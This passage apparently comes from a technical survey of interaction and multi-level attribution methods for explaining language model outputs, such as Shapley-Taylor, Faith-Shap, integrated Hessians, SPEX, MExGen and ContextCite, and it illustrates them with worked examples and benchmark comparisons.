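A text of $d$ units has $2^d - 1$ dividends, too many to report, so most explanations cover only single units and pairs. The common methods differ in how they assign the effects of larger sets to these units and pairs.

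The oldest is the Shapley interaction index, which averages the joint effect of a pair over the contexts it can appear in. If the units in $T$ are already present, the joint effect of $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

The index treats the pair as one player, adds all players in random order, and averages $\Delta_{ij}$ over the sets that come before the pair. "Un" and "helpful" come before "not" half of the time and after it the other half. Before "not", their joint effect is −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4. After "not", it is 1 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 2. The index is

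$$I_{\text{un, helpful}} = \tfrac12(-4) + \tfrac12(2) = -1.$$

Averaging can hide a change in an interaction's sign, just as it can for single tokens. The two pieces work against each other on their own and reinforce each other after "not", but the average of −1 reflects neither effect.

Two later indices assign values only to sets up to a chosen size, called the order. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives each single unit only the effect it has alone. At order 2, each pair gets its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it. The dividend of 6 is split among three pairs, so each gets 2.

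*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) adds terms for pairs to the weighted regression whose solution is the Shapley values. The scores of the units and pairs present in a text then predict the model's output as closely as possible, and exactly for the full text and the empty one. The table compares the results at order 2.

| | not | un | helpful | not, un | not, helpful | un, helpful | Sum |
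|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The pair scores in the first and last rows agree because the text has only three tokens. With more tokens, the two methods weight the contexts differently.

### What each index gives up

For single tokens, Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy additivity and three other properties. Tsai and colleagues stress that this uniqueness does not extend to interactions, where many indices satisfy all four. Each method therefore needs a further rule to single out one index. The Shapley interaction index satisfies only three of the four properties.

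It gives up additivity because its single scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output, and the pair scores come on top. In the table they sum to 3, while the model's output is 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess grows with the size of the interaction. If a model outputs 1 only when all $n$ words are present, the pair scores add up to $n/2$.

The index can also be zero for inputs that interact. Suppose a model flags a review if it contains at least two of three complaints. Each pair of complaints has a dividend of 1 and the three together have a dividend of −2, so the index gives every pair $1 - 2/2 = 0$. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3, which is easier to understand because no complaint has any effect alone.

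The Shapley-Taylor index is additive, but its scores for single items ignore context. Tsai and colleagues illustrate the problem with 11 people who each contribute 1 to a joint task that needs at least two of them. Friction within each pair subtracts 0.1 from the total. One would expect positive scores for people and negative scores for pairs. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0, because no one achieves anything alone, and each pair +0.1. Faith-Shap gives the expected signs, with 0.95 for each person and −0.091 for each pair.

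The scores for "not unhelpful" show a similar difference. For "unhelpful", the Shapley-Taylor scores for "un", "helpful" and their pair add up to 0 and the Faith-Shap scores add up to −1, while the model's output is −2. Faith-Shap is off by 1 for each of the six partial texts. Shapley-Taylor is exact for the three single tokens but off by 2 for each pair, so its total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap.

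Faith-Shap's scores depend on the order the user chooses. "Helpful" gets 0.5 at order 1, 1 at order 2 and 2 at order 3, where the scores equal the dividends. "Un" gets 0, −1 and 0 at the same orders. A Faith-Shap score for a single word is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the order. The −1 for "un" does not show that the model treats the prefix as negative on its own.

The pieces of a split word can be combined before or after interactions are calculated. In the Banzhaf version of the pair scores, the interaction of a two-piece word with another unit equals the sum of its pieces' interactions with that unit. This does not hold for the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives 2 for "not" with "un" and −1 for "not" with "helpful", a sum of 1, but gives 3 for "not" with "unhelpful" as one unit. It is best to define words as units before calculating interactions. "Not unhelpful" then has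 just two nonzero dividends, −2 for "unhelpful" and 3 for the two words together. These are easy to explain because "unhelpful" is a complaint and "not" more than cancels it.

### Pair scores on film reviews

Both papers apply their index to film reviews. Dhamdhere and colleagues used a convolutional network and found a strong interaction in "won't be disappointed", as expected from negation. In a review beginning "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "A" and "crisp" made up 0.48 of the total change in output. They suggest that the model gives "crisp" more weight because it comes at the start of the review. The score for "A" alone is nearly zero, so it would not reveal this effect.

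Because the exact calculation takes too long for a full review, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used integrated gradients to pick a few influential words and then scored only the pairs among them. This can miss important pairs. In "not unhelpful", "un" has an integrated gradients score of 0, so the screening would discard it, although it belongs to the two sets with the largest dividends.

Tsai and colleagues measured word interactions in a BERT model that classified the first two sentences of IMDB reviews with 82% accuracy. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never" and "forgot" had an interaction of +0.818, while each word alone had a negative score. To estimate pair scores for 15-word texts to the same precision, their index, Faith-Shap, needed 887 model runs, the Shapley-Taylor index 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. Computing the scores exactly takes 32,768 runs.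 The differences between the indices partly reflect the estimation methods, because Tsai and colleagues used a regression for Faith-Shap and random orderings for the other two.

### Second derivatives

Gradient methods can measure interactions without removing words. They use second derivatives, which show how the gradient for one input changes with another. The matrix of all second derivatives is the Hessian. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, derive their method, integrated Hessians, by applying integrated gradients twice. The integrated gradients score of input $i$ is itself a function of the inputs, so one can ask how much input $j$ contributes to it. For $i \neq j$ the answer is

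$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + st(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt.$$

The matrix also has an entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each input with itself. The entries in a row add up to that input's integrated gradients score, and all the entries add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Summing the entries over the coordinates of two embeddings gives a score for two tokens, and summing those scores over the pieces of two words gives a score for the words. Combining scores this way is not a problem, for the same reason as with integrated gradients.

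Janizek and colleagues compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", which suggests it had not learned this negation.

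The method needs a smooth model because it uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in piecewise linear ReLU networks. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without retraining. The method is slower than its competitors on a small network with five inputs, but scales better to more inputs. The researchers estimated that a sampled Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each.

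Janizek and colleagues call the entries $\Gamma_{ii}$ main effects, meaning what an input does apart from its interactions, but an input that does nothing alone can still have a nonzero $\Gamma_{ii}$. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, all four entries of the matrix are 1/4, so half of the output appears as main effects. This happens because the path runs through points where both inputs are partly present. In the smooth version of the "not unhelpful" model, "un" gets a main effect of −1/3 for the same reason.

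Two methods from 2026 also use second derivatives, but neither gives interactions between words. *H-Sets* (2026) finds interacting sets of features in image classifiers. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain models that generate text, but their method returns one nonnegative score per token:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

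Here $M_i$ measures how much the token reaches the predicted position through attention, $S_i$ is a sensitivity from the Hessian, and $I_i$ is the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Pramanik and colleagues describe the Hessian term as capturing interaction effects, but their formula for $S_i$ uses only the part of the Hessian that belongs to the token's own embedding, so it measures curvature within one token and leaves out the second derivatives between different tokens.

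HETA reportedly places more of its score on the relevant part of a text than nine other methods do, with a value of 5.10 on a LLaMA model compared with 3.78 for the next best. The measure scales all scores to sum to 1, then subtracts the score on an irrelevant passage from the score on the relevant one. A method with only nonnegative scores should then never exceed 1, so the reported values must involve some further scaling. Whatever the scaling, HETA can't show that "not" changes the effect of "bad".

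### Archipelago

An interaction score measures how far a joint effect departs from the sum of the individual effects, and its sign is easy to misread. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score by 2 and together lower it by 3. Their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, because adding the second word lowers the score by only 1 more. A display that colours positive scores green would show this pair in green, which readers could mistake for positive sentiment.

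This is the main argument in *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) for separating two tasks. Its framework, Archipelago, first uses the interaction to decide which words belong together, then gives the group an ordinary score.

1. For each pair of units, calculate the joint effect twice, once with all other units present and once with all of them absent. Square the two numbers and average them.
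2. Keep the pairs with the strongest interactions.
3. Merge pairs that share a unit, so that every unit ends up in exactly one group.
4. Score each group by the model's output on that group alone, minus the output on the empty text.

"Bad" and "awful" would form a group with a score of −3. For "not unhelpful", the strengths in step 1 are 18 between "not" and "un", 10 between "un" and "helpful", and 9 between "not" and "helpful". All three tokens merge into one group with a score of 1. Starting from whole words gives the same result.

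For $p$ units, step 1 takes about $p^2$ runs. The sentence about Sylvain has 13 units, so step 1 takes 184 runs, while computing all its dividends takes 8,192. Using fewer runs relies on the assumption that larger groups of real and absent words have no joint effect of their own. If two words interact only when a third is present and a fourth is absent, neither context in step 1 reveals the interaction.

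The group scores add up to the output if no interaction crosses from one group to another. In practice, the user decides how many interactions to keep. *H-Sets*, for example, fixes Archipelago at five groups in its image comparison. Keeping too few pairs leaves part of the output unexplained, and keeping too many can merge a whole sentence into one group. Step 4 also scores isolated fragments, which carries the risk that Jin and colleagues demonstrated with a retrained LSTM.

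### Interactions between spans

Some tasks depend on matching two parts of an input. In fact-checking, a model compares a claim with evidence, so a useful explanation shows which phrase in the claim corresponds to which phrase in the evidence. Sun (2026), in the University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of "the most populous county in the USA" in one part and "Los Angeles County" in the other. Single-token scores might highlight "USA" and "California", and token pairs might link these two words, but only the pair of spans connects the description to the name.

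The formula for scoring two tokens also works for two given spans if each span is treated as one unit. Finding the spans is harder because there are so many possible pairs. The sentence about Sylvain has 1,365 pairs of spans that don't overlap, and a claim with a paragraph of evidence has far more.

According to Sun, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023) avoid this search. They calculate interactions between tokens, build a network with the tokens as points and the interactions as links, and run Louvain community detection, an algorithm that finds groups with strong links inside them. These groups determine the span pairs. Errors in the token interactions carry over into the spans, and a weak link can determine whether a word joins a phrase.

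Sun compares explanations made of single tokens, token pairs and span pairs. Span pairs did best on most of the properties tested. However, Sun reports a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the highlighted text lowers the model's confidence. People tend to mark complete phrases, while the model may depend on only a few tokens inside them or on words outside them.

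### Finding interactions among hundreds of units

A text of 500 words has 124,750 pairs of words and more than 20 million sets of three. Methods that calculate every interaction up to a given size become impractical for much shorter texts. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier interaction benchmarks stop at about 20 units, while their method handles about 1,000.

SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few units. It looks for them with a Fourier transform, which writes the model's output as a sum of terms with plus or minus signs:

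$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T).$$

Removing or restoring one member of $T$ flips the sign of that term. For "not unhelpful", four of the eight coefficients are nonzero: 0.25 for "un", 0.75 for "not" with "un", −0.25 for "un" with "helpful", and −0.75 for all three. The coefficients contain the same information as the dividends but are less sensitive to noise. Computing a dividend for five units requires adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so small errors in the outputs can build up.

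The search resembles testing blood samples in pools:

1. Choose the texts to run so that each result mixes many coefficients, spread over 256 pools. If few coefficients are large, many pools contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with the same pools but a fixed set of units switched from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its units were switched.
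3. Read the pattern of sign changes over several such repeats as a code that identifies the units. SPEX uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other pools, which may leave one large coefficient in a pool that had two. Repeat until no new ones appear.

The paper's settings give about $3{,}840\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ units, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 units. There are over eight trillion sets of five among 1,000 units, too many even to list.

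Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning how well the interactions found predict the model's output on random partial texts. They used $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. They tested a DistilBERT model on film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B on two question-answering datasets. SPEX improved faithfulness by up to 20% compared with methods that score only single units. On short inputs, where calculating all interactions is feasible, the best existing indices did about as well as SPEX.

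*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer runs because it also assumes that large interactions contain smaller ones. If three words have a strong joint effect, some of the pairs among them probably do too. Butler and colleagues checked this by listing the largest coefficients for 20 inputs, and found that a set's subsets with one unit fewer were also on the list over 80% of the time. The assumption can fail, though. For the four nonzero coefficients of "not unhelpful", the share is only 42%, because "not" and "helpful" have no coefficient of their own. The 20 inputs came from sentiment classification with a BERT-type model and image captioning with an image-text model, so this check doesn't directly cover models that generate text.

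ProxySPEX runs the model on copies of the text with random parts missing and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. The trees find interactions by adding one unit at a time to a rule, which works well when larger effects build on smaller ones. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps about 200 of them.

| | SPEX | ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | few interactions matter, and they are small | the same, and large ones contain smaller ones |
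| Units | up to about 1,000 | 60 to 512 in the tests |
| Model runs for 100 units | about 20,000 | about a tenth for the same faithfulness |
| Gain in faithfulness over single-unit scores | up to 20% | about 15% to 25% |
| Language models tested | DistilBERT, Llama 3.2 3B | DistilBERT, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |

The baseline in the last comparison is LASSO, a linear regression that has one coefficient per unit and sets most of them to zero. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, and the advantage over LASSO grew with the number of runs. For a 512-word text, that is about 9,000 to 37,000 runs, which is still a lot for one explanation from a large model. Reducing the runs shortens the total time less than one might expect, by a factor of about 3 for DistilBERT.

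These gains were measured on random partial texts, in which about half of the units are missing. This is a demanding test of whether an explanation describes the model's general behaviour around the input, but few people want to know how a model reads a review with half its words removed. The test also puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because Shapley values divide up the output on the full text and give most weight to nearly full and nearly empty texts. Butler and colleagues cite $R^2$ values below zero for SHAP.

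A more practical test removes the units an explanation identifies as important and measures the change in output. ProxySPEX found units with over 20% more influence than those LASSO selected. With the same number of runs, SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews. So when runs are limited, a simple score per unit can be more useful than a poorly estimated set of interactions.

### Reading the results

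Even a short list of interactions can be hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the word "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but a list of four words doesn't rule out other explanations. Rewriting the puzzle without those words would be a better test.

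Comparison with human annotations is of limited help. In HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles, people marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, whereas SPEX returns combinations. For example, Kang and colleagues score an interaction by the share of its sentences that people marked, so a pair of marked sentences scores as highly as the complete set of three.

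Interactions also depend on how a method simulates an absent word. Dhamdhere and colleagues set the word's embedding to zero, Tsai and colleagues delete the word, and Kang and colleagues insert a mask token. There seems to be no direct measurement of how much this choice changes the interactions, but it can affect them more than it affects single scores because each dividend combines several outputs on incomplete text. If another way of removing words raised the model's output for "helpful" alone from 2 to 5 and changed nothing else, the four nonzero dividends of "not unhelpful" would go from 2, −3, −4 and 6 to 5, −6, −7 and 9. With whole words as units, the dividends would stay at −2 and 3.

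The choice of output can create interactions too. Suppose two words each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0, without interacting. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The words look redundant only because a probability can't exceed 1. Tsang and colleagues use logits for classifiers, which avoids this effect.

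Checking the few interactions that an explanation relies on takes little compute. Each pair needs eight model runs, four with the rest of the text present and four with it absent. Repeating these runs with a second way of removing words shows whether the interaction keeps the same sign.

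## Working on long prompts, from paragraphs down to words

On a long prompt, scoring each word can take too many model runs, even without measuring interactions. For a 2,000-word prompt, leave-one-out on words needs 2,001 runs. The model reads almost the whole prompt in each run, so it processes about four million words to explain one answer. SHAP's PartitionExplainer would need about 2.7 million runs to finish a balanced tree over the same 2,000 words.

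Many of those runs would show almost no effect, because a long text usually lets the model recover a single missing word. If a report calls the surgeon "Dr Lee" ten times, deleting one "Lee" changes little. Small effects are even harder to measure when the model returns only text. CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues that lets users set their own segments, requests ten answers for each edited prompt and counts how many contain a given word, such as "no". The estimated probability therefore moves in steps of 0.1. If the true probability is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so noise would hide the effect of a word that shifts the probability by 0.02.

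A map of 2,000 coloured words is also hard to read, and the same problem appears even in short prompts. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* gives the example of a coding prompt about vowels, where token scores spread the credit thinly over many tokens. Scores for the task description, the rule about upper and lower case, and the list of vowels are much easier to interpret.

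### From coarse units to fine ones

Coarse-to-fine refinement spends most of the model runs on the parts of the text that matter.

1. Divide the text at several levels, such as paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words.
2. Score the units at the coarsest level.
3. Keep the few with the highest scores.
4. Split those into units of the next level, and leave the rest of the text whole.
5. Score again, and repeat until the units are small enough.

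The procedure relies on most of the text having little effect, and some evidence supports this. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied summaries and answers written by Llama 3 8B. They counted a source sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. Few sentences met this condition, even in long texts.

The table counts the runs for the 2,000-word prompt. The refined versions split the three highest-scoring sentences into words.

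| Procedure | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Remove each word | 2,001 |
| Remove each sentence | 101 |
| Remove each sentence, then each word of the top three | 161 |
| Ten paragraphs, then the sentences of the top two, then the words of the top three sentences | 91 |
| Regression on random removals, ten runs per word | 20,000 |
| The same regression on sentences, then on 97 sentences and 60 words | 2,570 |

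With leave-one-out, the 97 sentences that stay whole keep their scores, so the second round only needs to score the 60 words. A regression estimates all units together, so its second round covers all 157 units.

### MExGen

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough test of refinement on generated text. Its method, MExGen, divides the text with a parser instead of the model's tokenizer. It builds a dependency tree for each sentence and makes every branch of up to ten words a phrase, dividing longer branches in the same way. A second pass joins leftover fragments to their neighbours, for example joining "to" with "the store". Punctuation, system prompts and template markers stay in the prompt but receive no score.

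MExGen then scores the units in one of three ways, always by deleting them:

- Leave-one-out.
- C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes at most two or three units at a time. Standard LIME removes about half of the text in an average run.
- L-SHAP, which calculates Shapley values using only the one or two nearest units on each side.

MExGen rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1, then splits each unit that is among the top $k$ and has a rescaled score above a threshold. With the smallest summarisation model, it split up to three sentences, each scoring in roughly the top third of the range. With the larger models, it split the highest-scoring quarter of the sentences, without a threshold.

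With the larger models, leave-one-out picks the sentences, and C-LIME then uses as many runs as the whole text has phrases. If each sentence of the 2,000-word prompt had four phrases, the total would be 501 runs. The number of runs therefore still grows with the length of the text, and refinement mostly gives each remaining unit more runs.

#### Models that return only text

A removal method needs a number to compare, but many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. For these models, MExGen measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography and the question of where Beyoncé was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing the sentence about her birthplace changes the answer to "Not in the context", which has a similarity of 0.01. Removing only "and raised" changes it to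 "She was born in Houston", which has a similarity of 0.4 even though the birthplace is still correct. Using similarity scores can therefore assign importance to words that affect only the phrasing.

The similarity measures include the cosine between the embeddings of the two answers and BERTScore, which matches their words by meaning. On summaries written by DistilBART, the unit rankings from five such measures correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available. When they are not, the closest substitute in this test was BERTScore, with the cosine about level.

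#### Results

The tests covered news summaries (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD). Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the units with the highest score per token until 20% of the text was gone, and plotted how far the output moved from the original as text was removed. The table gives the area under that curve, where higher is better. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

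| Model | Data | PartitionExplainer | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART | XSUM | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | XSUM | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | XSUM | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| | SQuAD | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
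| Flan-T5-Large | SQuAD | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |

MExGen beats the PartitionExplainer in seven of eight rows, although the PartitionExplainer had at least as many runs. Leave-one-out is at most about 10% behind the best version, which suggests that the choice of units matters more than how they are scored. Scoring can still matter, since on XSUM with DistilBART, Captum's LIME did clearly worse than C-LIME with the same units and number of runs. None of these comparisons includes scores for every phrase in the text, so they don't show how much refinement misses.

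Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two models to rank the numbered parts of an article by importance to the summary. For Granite 3.3 8B, with log-probabilities as the measure, MExGen's area was about twice that of the model's own ranking on XSUM (18.9 against 9.5) and more than twice on CNN/Daily Mail. For DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, the best version of MExGen had an only slightly larger area than the model's ranking (14.1 against 13.5), and the leave-one-out version tied with the model's ranking.

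In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared highlighted articles. They rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP, though the two have similar faithfulness scores in the table. They showed no significant preference between C-LIME and the PartitionExplainer, whose scores differ widely for the same model and data. People apparently can't tell from the highlights how faithful an explanation is. When shown a display with phrases and one with sentences only, 56% preferred the one with phrases, but the difference was not significant. The articles were ordinary news stories, so the preference might be stronger on longer texts.

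### Thresholds and user-defined segments

Hierarchical perturbation also works from large pieces to small ones, but it doesn't need a parser. It divides the prompt into large overlapping chunks and removes each one in turn to score it. It then splits every chunk that scores above a threshold, such as the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. The number of model runs depends on how many parts of the text matter.

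Suppose only one word in the 2,000-word prompt matters, and the chunks start at 200 words and overlap by half. The first round has 19 chunks, two of which contain the word. Those two cover 300 words, which divide into five overlapping chunks of 100 words. If the chunks keep halving, the search reaches the word after about 55 runs, including one on the full prompt. If every part matters, the search can take more runs than removing each word once, because the large chunks and the overlaps add runs.

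CafGa lets the user choose the segments. In an example by Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o mini correctly refused to recommend a restaurant to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. Two sentences scored highest, one about the restaurant's signature dish, steak tartare, and one about the customer's dislike of raw meat. The user then put phrases such as "signature and only dish" in their own segments to check whether the model had used the fact that there was nothing else to order. These phrases scored high, and the fidelity of the explanation rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity here measures how quickly the answer changes as the top-scoring segments are deleted, relative to the share of words removed. Smaller segments have an advantage in this test because they contain fewer filler words.

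Ten people created explanations with CafGa, and four others compared them with automatic ones. The judges found the human-made explanation the most helpful in 64% of cases, MExGen's in 28% and the PartitionExplainer's in 8%. The lead was largest on questions that require several facts (75%), where people can draw segments around each fact. With only four judges and ten sets of explanations, this is weak evidence. The judges also rated helpfulness, which the MExGen survey shows can be far from faithfulness. The six creators with machine-learning experience rated the tool's ease of use at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 from the four without.

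CafGa calculates Shapley values for the segments with KernelSHAP. The standard implementation uses up to $2n + 2048$ subsets for $n$ segments, so with ten answers per subset, 20 segments could require 20,880 answers. The interactive version uses fewer to keep the wait short. Boyle and colleagues note that a few large segments are faster to score but can hide important details, and that users need better guidance on how many segments to choose.

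### Fixed units for code prompts

Code prompts often have natural parts, so finding units may not require a search. FeatureSHAP, the method in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, divides a prompt into features such as the task description and each requirement. For source code, the features can be method signatures, blocks or pieces of documentation. FeatureSHAP removes combinations of features, measures how similar the model's output remains to the original, and uses these similarities to calculate Shapley values. A prompt with six features has only 64 subsets.

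To test the scores, the researchers added irrelevant features to prompts and kept only cases in which the output stayed the same. FeatureSHAP gave these features negligible scores and did better than token-level methods, scores produced by a language model, and random scores. The test is good at detecting credit given to irrelevant features, but it can't detect when the method overlooks a relevant requirement.

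FeatureSHAP took a few seconds per explanation and cost substantially less than token-level alternatives. In a survey of 37 professionals who use language models for programming, participants said the explanations helped them judge the models' output. If a requirement scores near zero, the model may have ignored it, which could mean a bug, or it may have met the requirement anyway. Reading or running the code can show which.

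### Sentences only or tokens only

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores sentences by default and doesn't split them further. Each run removes a random set of sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability of the original answer. A LASSO regression then predicts the log-odds of that probability from the sentences present, and its coefficients are the scores. A few runs can be enough when few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs sufficed for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out needs 99.

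Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and embedding similarity. It also ranked an injected malicious instruction as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of cases. Sentence scores are enough for that task because the user only needs to find the instruction. For word-level scores, ContextCite can replace the first round of refinement. If 32 runs were enough for the 2,000-word prompt, scoring the words of the top three sentences would bring the total to 93 runs.

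*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, starts from single tokens and is designed to trace specific names, numbers or years in an answer. For each token in the source text, it stores an embedding of the words before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the ten stored positions whose preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token. It then computes Shapley values for a simple predictor that copies the token at the most similar position.

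The method never runs the model on shortened text, so its scores reflect this lookup, not how the model would respond if text were removed. A source token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. In the restaurant example, neither "raw" nor "tartare" could get a positive score for the answer "no".

TokenShapley works well when the answer quotes the source. On QuoteSum, where people marked the passage behind each short answer, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time for Llama 3 8B, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares hidden states. Xiao and colleagues also added up the token scores to find the sentences on Wikipedia pages that contain an answer. This was about as accurate as ContextCite with 256 runs (F1 scores of 0.417 and 0.412 for the top five sentences).

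The order changed in a test on news articles, which measured how much less likely the original summary became after the top sentences were removed. For Llama 3 8B, the log-probability fell by 1.01 with TokenShapley and by 1.38 with ContextCite using 64 runs. This is expected, since copying is only part of writing a summary. These comparisons tested passages and sentences, so they provide little evidence that the token scores within a sentence are accurate.

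### Where refinement goes wrong

Boyle and colleagues criticise MExGen because it can miss important parts of units that don't get the highest scores. Suppose a model decides whether to recommend a hotel and reads "The room was spotless, but the bed was broken." If the first half raises the log-odds of "yes" by 2 and the second lowers them by 1.8, the sentence scores only 0.2, so MExGen would split "Breakfast was fine", with a score of 0.5, first. It would never split a sentence that scores −3, because it ranks signed scores. Ranking by absolute value fixes the problem for the −3 sentence, but the sentence about the room would still rank below the one about breakfast.

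A relative threshold can cause the same fault. If four chunks score 10, 4, 4 and 0, the midpoint is 5, so hierarchical perturbation discards both chunks that score 4.

The final map doesn't show whether the first round missed important words. Splitting a few randomly chosen low-scoring sentences and scoring their words tests for this. If any of these words scores higher in absolute value than words in the refined sentences, the first round was too strict. Testing three sentences takes 60 more runs.

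If a patient's record mentions a penicillin allergy on both the first and last pages, removing either mention alone doesn't change the answer, so both score zero and neither gets split. Removing the whole record takes one run and reveals the problem if the answer changes greatly even though the sentence scores are small.

Finding the two sentences is harder. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 sentences, so even if C-LIME used 500 runs to test different pairs, it would have only a 10% chance of testing the right one. L-SHAP would miss this pair because it covers only close neighbours. Removing a random half of the text works better. If either mention alone is enough to raise the log-odds by 4, a regression on random halves gives each mention a weight of about 2, because the other mention is absent half of the time.

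Splitting text at full stops can cut a fact in half, for example by turning "Do not exceed approx. 40 mg" into "Do not exceed approx." and "40 mg". If a model correctly answers that 50 mg is too much, removing either half can remove the whole reason for the answer. Each half's score then reflects the full effect, and the two halves fill two of the three places for refinement. To detect this, one can remove neighbouring sentences together and compare the effect with the sum of their separate scores.

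| Relation between two sentences | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One fact cut in two | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Merging the two halves of a split fact into one unit corrects the scores. Overlapping chunks, as in hierarchical perturbation, make such splits less likely, because a fact that crosses the border of one chunk often lies inside the next. The same problem can occur between phrases, so it is worth repeating the test on the highest-scoring phrases or words.

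For the 2,000-word prompt, it takes 224 runs to test all 99 pairs of neighbouring sentences, split three low-scoring sentences into words, remove the whole text once and run 64 random halves. The explanation itself takes another 161 runs, for a total of 385, which is less than a fifth of the 2,000 needed to remove each word separately.

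## Checking that a word-level or phrase-level explanation holds up

Many tests of attribution scores give different results when the units get longer, even if the explanation is no better or worse, so comparing units of different sizes requires extra controls.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring units and records how far the output falls. Removing the same number of units gives coarser explanations an advantage because it deletes more text. Five words usually contain more than five tokens, and five sentences contain far more.

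A made-up text has ten sentences of 20 tokens each. Five words account for the whole prediction. The tokenizer splits each of them into two pieces, and each piece adds 0.5 to the logit. One sentence contains two of these words, and three other sentences contain one each. The table compares three explanations that all rank their units perfectly.

| Unit | Tokens in the top five | Drop, top five | Drop, five random units of the same length | Drop, top 10% of the text | Drop, random 10% |
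|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 5 | 2.5 | 0.13 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Word | 10 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Sentence | 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

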